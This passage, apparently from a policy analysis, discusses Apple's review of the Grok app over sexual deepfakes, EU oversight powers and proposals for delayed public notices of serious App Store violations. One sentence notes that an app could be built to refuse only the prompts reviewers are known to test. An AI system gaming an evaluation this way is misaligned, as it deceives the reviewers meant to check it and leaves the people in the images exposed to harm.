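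The statement also goes to the app's developer, not to the women in the pictures. xAI needed to know why Apple had rejected its app, but Apple would have told it anyway under its ordinary procedures. The public database is little help to the women, because its entries don't normally identify the app.

The Commission has a stronger power. It can demand information from Apple and fine it up to 1% of its yearly worldwide turnover for a misleading answer. That could be more than $4 billion. In October 2025, before the Grok scandal, the Commission asked Apple and Google how they managed the risk of people downloading harmful apps, including nudify apps. But the Commission doesn't usually publish the answers, so the public may learn no more from them than it did from Apple's private letter to the senators.

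Apple must also assess the App Store's risks every year, including the risks of illegal content and gender-based violence, and have an outside auditor check its compliance. It later publishes reports on both, but can leave out confidential information. Apple could discuss Grok in a future report, but the law doesn't require it to describe each case.

### What could Apple publish safely?

Apple has some good reasons not to publish everything. Developers tell reviewers about unreleased features, and competitors would want to read those notes. Publishing every rejection would embarrass small developers over crashes and missing information. Developers might also be less honest about a fault if they expected their answers to be public. Anyone who knew exactly which requests Apple's reviewers tried could build an app that refused those and allowed others.

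These are reasons to withhold the notes, the test prompts and most routine rejections, but not the fact that Apple found a serious violation in a very popular app. In July, within two days of San Francisco's letters, Apple told reporters about its four warnings while they were still pending, though it didn't name the developers.

The simplest improvement would be for Apple to publish more detailed figures: how many apps it warned, rejected and removed for making sexual deepfakes, how many it found on its own, and how long each step took. The senators asked Meta for similar information about advertisements, and publishing it wouldn't reveal any developer's secrets.

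No one would have learned about Grok from totals, though. For serious cases, Apple could publish a short notice after a delay, giving the app's name, the rule it broke, and the dates of the finding, any warning and the approval. Apple could also say how often the app failed its final test, without publishing the prompts.

Security researchers already use delays like this. Google's Project Zero, which looks for software flaws, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If Apple had started a 90-day clock at its first finding against Grok in January, the notice would have come out in April, the same month as NBC's story. The public would have learned about the finding no later than it did, and would also have had the rule and the dates.

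Apple could limit these notices to apps above a certain size and to rules about serious harm. In 2025 it removed 601 apps under its rules on sexual content and user-generated content, so even a notice for every removal would mean about 12 a week. Notices for warnings would add an unknown number.

A regulator or independent auditor could see the rest in confidence, including the prompts and the developer's replies. This would matter most for a verdict like "substantially improved", which a notice could include without showing whether it was true. An auditor could rerun the tests, including months later, after the developer had changed its servers.
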